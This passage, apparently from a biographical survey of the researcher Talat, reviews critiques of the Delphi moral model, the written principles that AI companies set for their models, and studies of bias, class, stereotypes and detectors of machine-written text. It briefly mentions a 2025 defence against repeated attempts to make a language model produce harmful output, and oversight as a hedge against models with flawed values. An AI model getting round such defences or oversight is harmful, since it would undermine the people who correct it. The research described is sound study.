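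That defence does not cover all of Delphi's mistakes. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, people had rated the wrongness of such acts at an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 as wrong. Even if morals and manners overlap, Delphi failed here to predict what people think, which was its task.

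The preprint also contains a section on diversity that Talat and colleagues dropped from the 2022 version. Delphi's developers had used the word "diverse" 16 times without showing that the annotators differed in age, gender, background or moral outlook. The available information suggested that most were white and North American. In 2025 the developers, Jiang and colleagues, agreed that the judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and called for data from a broader population.

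Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's answers reflected values that psychologists had associated in earlier studies with young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. They gave it standard moral questionnaires, rewording the items because small changes in phrasing could alter the result. The answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity.

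However, the same experiment qualifies the critique, because Fraser and colleagues found Delphi's ethical framework "surprisingly consistent". The exceptions included its answers on sacrificing one person to save several. Delphi rejected this in the questionnaire and in eight short stories, but returned "It's ok" for diverting a runaway streetcar towards one man to save five.

### From prediction to prescription

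Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people believe, not what they should do. Talat and colleagues replied that a system that labels an act wrong is prescribing behavior, whatever its developers intend.

Jiang and colleagues answered this criticism by name in the revised version of their paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose organisers have asked people about their moral beliefs since 1981 and publish the most common answers without endorsing them. Jiang and colleagues likewise warned people not to use Delphi for advice.

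The comparison does not fit Delphi, which returned a verdict rather than reporting how many people hold each view. Jiang and colleagues themselves gave "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive statement and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a prescriptive one. Delphi's answers take the prescriptive form. The team also used Delphi's output as a standard for choosing the more morally acceptable sentences for computer-generated stories.

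A related dispute is over whether averaging people's opinions can answer moral questions. Talat and colleagues recalled a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. They argued that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that someone can check. They gave the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is widespread in Europe. Majority agreement would not make this prejudice right, but a model trained on public opinion could adopt it.

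Jiang and colleagues answered with a similar contest, in which people guess the number of marbles in a jar. They took no position on whether objective moral truths exist, but argued that averaging many people's judgments might approach such truths if they do. Otherwise, the judgments could still serve as raw material for a morality that people construct.

But averaging works only when people's errors differ. Suppose each guess equals the true number plus a shared error *b* and an individual random error. Averaging *n* independent guesses reduces the variance of the random part in proportion to 1/*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. A common prejudice is a shared error, so the marble analogy does not resolve the problem in the Roma example, even if moral truths exist.

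Talat and colleagues had argued that building one moral standard from conflicting judgments amounts to wanting a self-contradictory ideal. The strongest reply from Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, was that this is philosophically mistaken, since people can start from conflicting judgments and still reach consistent principles. The philosopher John Rawls described such a method, known as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgments and principles until the two fit together. The reply refutes the general argument, but Jiang and colleagues admitted that Delphi did not resolve conflicts this way.

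They moved closer to it in 2025 with a hybrid system. It breaks a situation into parts and collects judgments on each from Delphi, along with judgments from explicit rules such as "do not kill". It then marks which judgments contradict each other and searches for the answer that best satisfies the constraints. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult cases that users had devised, but fell by 2.0% on the ordinary test. The system also shows which rule or judgment led to an answer, so a critic can challenge that rule or judgment directly.

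### Debate and accountability

Talat and colleagues argued that societies form their ethics through disagreement, as the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of LGBTQ+ people show, so people need a right to contest prevailing norms. On this view, a model that turns existing opinions into rulings offers "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a way to take part.

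Delphi also made it hard to tell who was responsible for a judgment. A crowdworker who calls an act wrong can defend that judgment or withdraw it, but Delphi combined many crowdworkers' judgments into new ones that none of them had made or could control. If a company built a similar model into an automated system, the people affected might not know whom to challenge.

As an alternative, Talat and colleagues proposed treating AI safety like a seat belt, which prevents injuries without understanding ethics. Developers could study and reduce particular harms and leave moral decisions to people. This approach is sensible for many systems but harder to apply to a general chatbot. If a user asks whether to report a relative to the police, any advice or even a refusal to advise reflects some view of what is right.

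### Models with written principles

AI companies now publish the principles they want such chatbots to follow. Anthropic issued a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October. Both companies set some firm limits and otherwise ask their models to use judgment. Talat and colleagues wrote before either document appeared, but several of their objections apply to this approach.

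The documents are openly prescriptive, so they do not confuse description with prescription. Unlike the common sense behind Delphi's answers, they also have identifiable authors, so a critic can quote a sentence from the constitution and ask Anthropic to defend it. However, a published principle does not prove that a model follows it.

The objection about democracy still applies. Anyone may criticise the principles, but the companies decide whether to change them. They have replaced the average judgment of a crowd with the decisions of a much smaller group. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but it does not give the public a vote.

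Anthropic's constitution generally places respect for human oversight above the model's own ethical judgment, because current models may have flawed values. Like the seat belt, this is meant to limit the damage if they do. But Anthropic still asks the model to make moral judgments, which Talat and colleagues wanted developers to avoid.

Researchers also continue to treat morality as something a model can be tested on. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They found that the tests focused mainly on whether models could match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios.

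In the preprint, Talat and colleagues wrote that current models had nothing resembling agency. As a statement about what models can do, this is out of date, because models now work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. They can also give reasons and respond to objections, which Delphi's short verdicts did not allow. Success at long tasks does not settle the separate question of whether a model can bear moral responsibility. The concern about accountability has become more urgent, because an agent's mistake may be an action that affects other people before anyone can object.

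### Authoritarianism, colonialism and prediction

Talat's current aims are broader than the critique of Delphi. On their website, Talat describes their research as decolonial and anti-capitalist. They want to provide evidence that the mathematics of current machine learning lends itself to authoritarianism, colonialism and forms of domination such as white supremacy and patriarchy, and to develop methods that resist these. The Centre for Technomoral Futures describes the aim more cautiously, mentioning only fairness and equity. According to HIIG, Talat is interested in how "distributional thinking" reinforces marginalisation and challenges democratic institutions.

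*Disembodied Machine Learning* supports the part about colonialism most directly, because it describes how one group can impose its view on others in the name of objectivity. The Delphi critique is more relevant to authoritarianism, because it describes rulings that nobody can contest. But both arguments are conceptual, and neither shows that the mathematics is responsible.

The loss function behind models like Delphi only partly supports the claim. If 70 of 100 annotators call an act wrong and 30 call it acceptable, the loss is lowest when the model assigns those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model therefore retains the minority view, which is lost only when developers take a majority vote before training or show users only the most likely answer. But the standard formula also counts every label equally, so a group that supplies 2% of the labels has little influence, however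 much it knows about the abuse it receives. Developers can give the group's labels more weight, but they first have to decide that the group deserves it. The broader political claim is still a research programme, and Talat subtitled their 2024 Berlin lecture "Working thoughts on Surveillance and Authoritarianism".

The 2025 position paper on radicalisation warns against concentrating on prediction, and simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose that 10 of a forum's 100,000 users will commit violence, and that a model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag nine future attackers and about 1,000 other people. If police acted on these results, they would put all of them under suspicion, mostly for things they were never going to do. Researchers can study how extremist communities change their language without producing a list of suspects.

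## Literature surveys and tests of language technology

Since 2021, Talat and various co-authors have also surveyed what NLP researchers write about race, class, bias and democracy, to check how common the habits Talat criticises are. Such surveys show which topics interest researchers and how they define their terms, but not how well their software works, so Talat and others have also tested the software directly.

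### Race and social class

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) lists Talat as the third of four authors. The team searched the ACL Anthology, an online library of NLP papers, for the words "race", "racial" and "racism", and found 165 papers. They discarded those that barely dealt with the subject, including 37 that mentioned racism only as a type of abuse or a label for it, and sorted the remaining 79 by task and main aim.

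Twenty-one of the 79 papers were about abusive language, and 20 used language technology to study society or social media. None dealt with machine translation, although an earlier survey of bias in general had found eight papers on that task. Much of the research relied on the same few sources. Eleven papers used lists of names that supposedly sound Black or white. Some of these names came from a 1998 study in which researchers asked psychology students to judge them. A model that treats the listed names equally may still work badly for Black people with other names.

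In their survey, Field and colleagues observed that researchers who looked for racial bias in NLP systems had usually found it. Researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish, which weakens this evidence. The survey is more convincing about who takes part in the research. Of 2,695 author affiliations at five major conferences in 2018, only five were in Africa.

Three years later, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, borrowed the method to study social class. They searched the titles and abstracts in the Anthology for terms such as "caste", "income" and "working class" equivalents like "blue collar". They found 78 papers and kept 20 after removing those that mentioned class only in passing. (The paper also gives the number as 21, and its table lists 21.)

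In the survey's breakdown, about two thirds of these papers studied language and class, for example by predicting Twitter users' incomes. Of the rest, four concerned technology for poorer countries, and three collected data on class without using it. This contradicts the abstract, which says that most of the papers went no further than collecting information about annotators. The total is still strikingly small, but it cannot be compared directly with the 79 papers on race, because Field and colleagues searched more than titles and abstracts.

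Nine papers measured class by income, five by education, and one by the prices of restaurants that people had reviewed or visited. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommended collecting several objective measures, such as education, income and occupation. Failing that, they suggested asking people to place themselves on a ladder from least to most privileged.

### When a bias score is useful

In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (2024), Pieter Delobelle, Giuseppe Attanasio, Debora Nozza, Blodgett and Talat reviewed 146 papers that proposed bias measures. They looked for the information that makes a measure actionable, meaning its results help someone decide what to do. The papers often did not make clear what their measures were for or whether they were reliable, and some omitted this information entirely.

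Suppose a company learns that its language model has a gender bias score of 0.4. If nobody has explained what the score predicts, how much it varies or what value is acceptable, the company cannot tell whether to change the model. A more actionable test might show a platform that its moderation classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless posts in African-American English and 6% of other harmless posts, with a margin of error of one percentage point. The platform then knows which mistake to reduce and whom it harms, so it can add harmless posts in African-American English to the training data and repeat the test. Until the gap narrows, moderators can check the flagged posts.

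*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) examined ten large language models on two tasks that involved allocating a limited resource. Common bias measures, including the average gap between groups, did not reliably capture disparities in who received the resource.

For example, suppose five men and five women apply for three interviews. A model gives every woman a score of 6, three of the men a 9, and the other two men a 1 and a 2. Both groups average 6, but men get all three interviews.

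### What researchers mean by "democratization"

AI researchers often write that their work "democratizes" a technology. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), with Talat as last of four authors, studied this use of the word in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*. They searched the ACL Anthology and the papers of three machine learning conferences, up to November 2023, for the letters "democra". After removing irrelevant uses, such as names of organisations, they had 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

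In 213 of the papers, researchers wrote about democratizing something, by which they usually meant making it cheaper or easier to use. In 59% of these papers they did not explain what would bring this about, and in 75% they gave no goal. These figures come from excerpts, which may leave out explanations given elsewhere in a paper, so the team also read 30 papers in full. They found none in which the researchers had considered what they were democratizing or planned how to do it.

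Researchers who wrote about democracy in other contexts more often connected it with debate and collective decisions, but they too used the word loosely. Different researchers applied it to majority voting, consensus or random selection, which are incompatible ways of deciding.

Subramonian and colleagues recommended that writers say "access" when they mean only access, because a company can give everyone free access to a chatbot and still make every decision about it alone. *Don’t Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* warns against dismissing the idea of democratizing AI too quickly, and answers eight common arguments for dismissing it. The survey is compatible with that warning, since Subramonian and colleagues wanted more public control of AI and objected only to calling something democratic when it lacked such control.

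### Misuse and humanlike chatbots

For their work on dual use, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers and practitioners. Most respondents were concerned that others might misuse their work but took only limited action to prevent it. The team also based its definition of dual use on the answers.

The definition of dual use covers only intentional harm, such as a government adapting a hate speech classifier to find its critics. It excludes accidents, such as the classifier wrongly removing a joke. Kaffee and colleagues designed their checklist to fit into conferences' existing ethics reviews, so that researchers would consider possible misuse before publishing. Their survey is evidence of what researchers worry about, but not of how often misuse happens.

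*Mirages*, of which Talat was the last of five authors, reviews the linguistic cues that lead people to treat a chatbot as a person. Abercrombie and colleagues accepted that people will inevitably do this to some extent, but argued that designers can strengthen or weaken the tendency. They worried that it could lead to excessive trust, reinforce gender stereotypes and shape people's ideas of acceptable language. For instance, an assistant with a woman's voice that obeys every order could strengthen the idea that women should serve. The review does not measure how often these harms occur.

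### Social class on screen

*Classist Tools*, by Cercas Curry and three colleagues, including Talat as third author, tested whether software works equally well on the speech of different social classes. The linguist William Labov had shown in 1964 that class affects how people speak. He asked staff in New York department stores for goods he knew were on the fourth floor, and those in higher-status stores dropped the *r* sounds in "fourth floor" less often.

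The team knew of no suitable dataset of real speakers, so they used 95,000 utterances from 19 English-language films and television series. Three annotators labelled each production by the class, race and region of its main characters. They could not reliably match lines to characters, so everyone in a production has the same label.

To test speech recognition, the team compared transcripts from three systems with the subtitles. In the American series, the systems made fewer errors for higher-class characters and for white characters. The paper shows these gaps in a chart but does not give the numbers.

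For language modelling, the team measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*), where *p* is the model's probability for each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. The table gives the means for American series.

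| Main characters | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Black, lower class | 329 |
| Black, middle to upper class | 260 |
| White, lower class | 275 |
| White, lower to middle class | 343 |
| White, middle class | 229 |
| White, middle to upper class | 206 |
| White, upper class | 302 |

Perplexity was 27% higher for lower-class Black characters than for middle- to upper-class ones. Cercas Curry and colleagues concluded that lower status leads to higher perplexity, but upper-class white speech was harder for the models to predict than lower-class white speech. Perplexity was higher for Black than for white characters in both class groups, by 19% in the lower class and 26% in the middle to upper class.

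Some of these groups contain a single series. All the middle- to upper-class Black speech comes from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, and all the upper-class white speech comes from *Arrested Development*. Both are comedies, so the scores may reflect a writer's style as much as a social class. The team also counted *Trailer Park Boys* as American, but it is Canadian.

The team also ran four popular grammar-correction tools. All four made the smallest changes, on average, to upper-class speech, but there was no steady trend across the other classes. The team reported that the tools corrected lower-class speech more often, but they compared the number of corrected utterances, and the American part of the collection has 20,119 lower-class utterances and only 8,561 upper-class ones. The percentage corrected in each class would be better evidence.

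One tool corrected "I'm off the skag", a line from *Trainspotting* about giving up heroin, to "I'm off the grid". A messaging app that did this would change the meaning of its user's message.

Cercas Curry and colleagues gave several reasons for using scripted speech to represent real speakers. It avoids collecting sensitive information about private people, actors train to reproduce accents, and linguists have found important similarities between television dialogue and conversation. *The Wire* reportedly cast many Baltimore natives. But the team acknowledged that scriptwriters may stereotype their characters, and that most of the series about Black Americans on their initial list revolved around the drug trade.

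Scripts are therefore a reasonable way to look for problems, but they give poor estimates of how large those problems are for real people. The test also cannot show what causes a gap. A speech recogniser might make more errors on a crime drama because its training data included too few similar accents, or because the scenes were noisy. Researchers could better separate these explanations by recording real speakers of different classes, with their consent, reading and discussing the same material.

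### Stereotypes in 16 languages

In a 2022 paper on measuring bias across languages, Talat and 15 co-authors called for better documentation, more attention to cultural differences and tests for more than gender bias. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) put much of this into practice. Talat, the last author, managed the project, chaired its working group with Mitchell and Aurélie Névéol, and helped to design the method, collect the data and write the paper.

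The team recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages rather than translate an American test. The speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, translated each one into English and then into the other languages, and recorded where people would recognise it. The dataset has 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, although one version of the abstract gives the number of regions as 20. Nineteen of the 37 are Arabic-speaking countries, and none is in southern Africa.

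The team paired stereotypes with contrasting statements about another group. To test a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions:

(1/|*S*|) log *P*(*S* | *B*) − (1/|*C*|) log *P*(*C* | *B*)

Here *B* is the opening that both sentences share, *S* is the rest of the stereotype and *C* is the rest of the contrast. Dividing by the number of tokens in each ending, |*S*| and |*C*|, keeps an ending from scoring worse just because it is longer. For example, if a model gives "girls" a probability of 0.10 in the stereotype "nail polish is for girls" and "boys" 0.05 in the contrast, and each word is one token, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model favours the stereotype.

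Mitchell and colleagues presented detailed results for gender stereotypes in English and Chinese, using models from the Qwen2 and Llama 3 families. The highest average score was 0.43, for the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese stereotypes about women. Llama 3 scored −0.11 on Chinese stereotypes about men, a slight preference for the contrasts. Scores differed significantly between languages, models and types of stereotype, so a developer who tests a model only in English could miss problems in other languages.

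The team also asked five chat models whether they agreed with the stereotypes. None gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi. In further trials, models often rejected insults but accepted flattering generalisations. When given the Portuguese for "blondes are dumb", one Qwen2 model replied that it was unfair to judge people by their hair. The same model agreed that the Japanese are intelligent and praised their culture and manners.

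The probability score is hard to interpret on its own. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared scores of this kind with tests of whether a model labels one sentence as following from another. They found that the two correlated very weakly and that neither was better in every case, and they recommended using both, along with tests on the tasks people use a model for. A score of 0.43 is therefore open to the objection Talat and others had raised about actionability, because a developer cannot tell from it what harm to expect.

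Other researchers have since reused the data. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) required sentences that name a group before describing it, in words that would also fit another group. That ruled out "Working women can't be good mothers", because changing "women" to "men" would also require changing "mothers". Of the 304 stereotypes, 194 were usable in English and 158 in Chinese.

Newer tests cover more recent models and more open-ended writing. *StereoTales* (2026) examined stories that 23 models, including leading commercial ones, wrote in ten languages. Its 247 human annotators were in the UK, whereas SHADES drew on people who knew each culture.

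*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) tested six models on 12,000 items based on Reddit posts in four languages. The posts preserve the way local people write, but their content differs between languages, so the results cannot isolate the effect of language. The translated sentences in SHADES are easier to compare, though some may describe a stereotype that hardly exists in the culture concerned. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviewed earlier work and found no single pattern across languages, which fits the uneven results from SHADES.

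### Detectors of machine-written text

Talat was also the last of six authors on *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2025), led by Jad Doughman. The team tested classifiers meant to distinguish human writing from a model's on texts that varied in style and difficulty. The classifiers did well on complex texts but often misjudged easy ones, and in some cases did no better than chance.

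A detector with this weakness can still have a high average score if most of the test texts are complex. A school that relied on such a detector might get its least reliable results for pupils who write simply. Doughman and his co-authors recommended that researchers consider style and reading difficulty when testing detectors.

Talat continued to co-write technical work in these years, including a 2023 method for training hate speech classifiers without gathering users' posts in one place and a 2025 defence against repeated attempts to make a language model produce harmful output.
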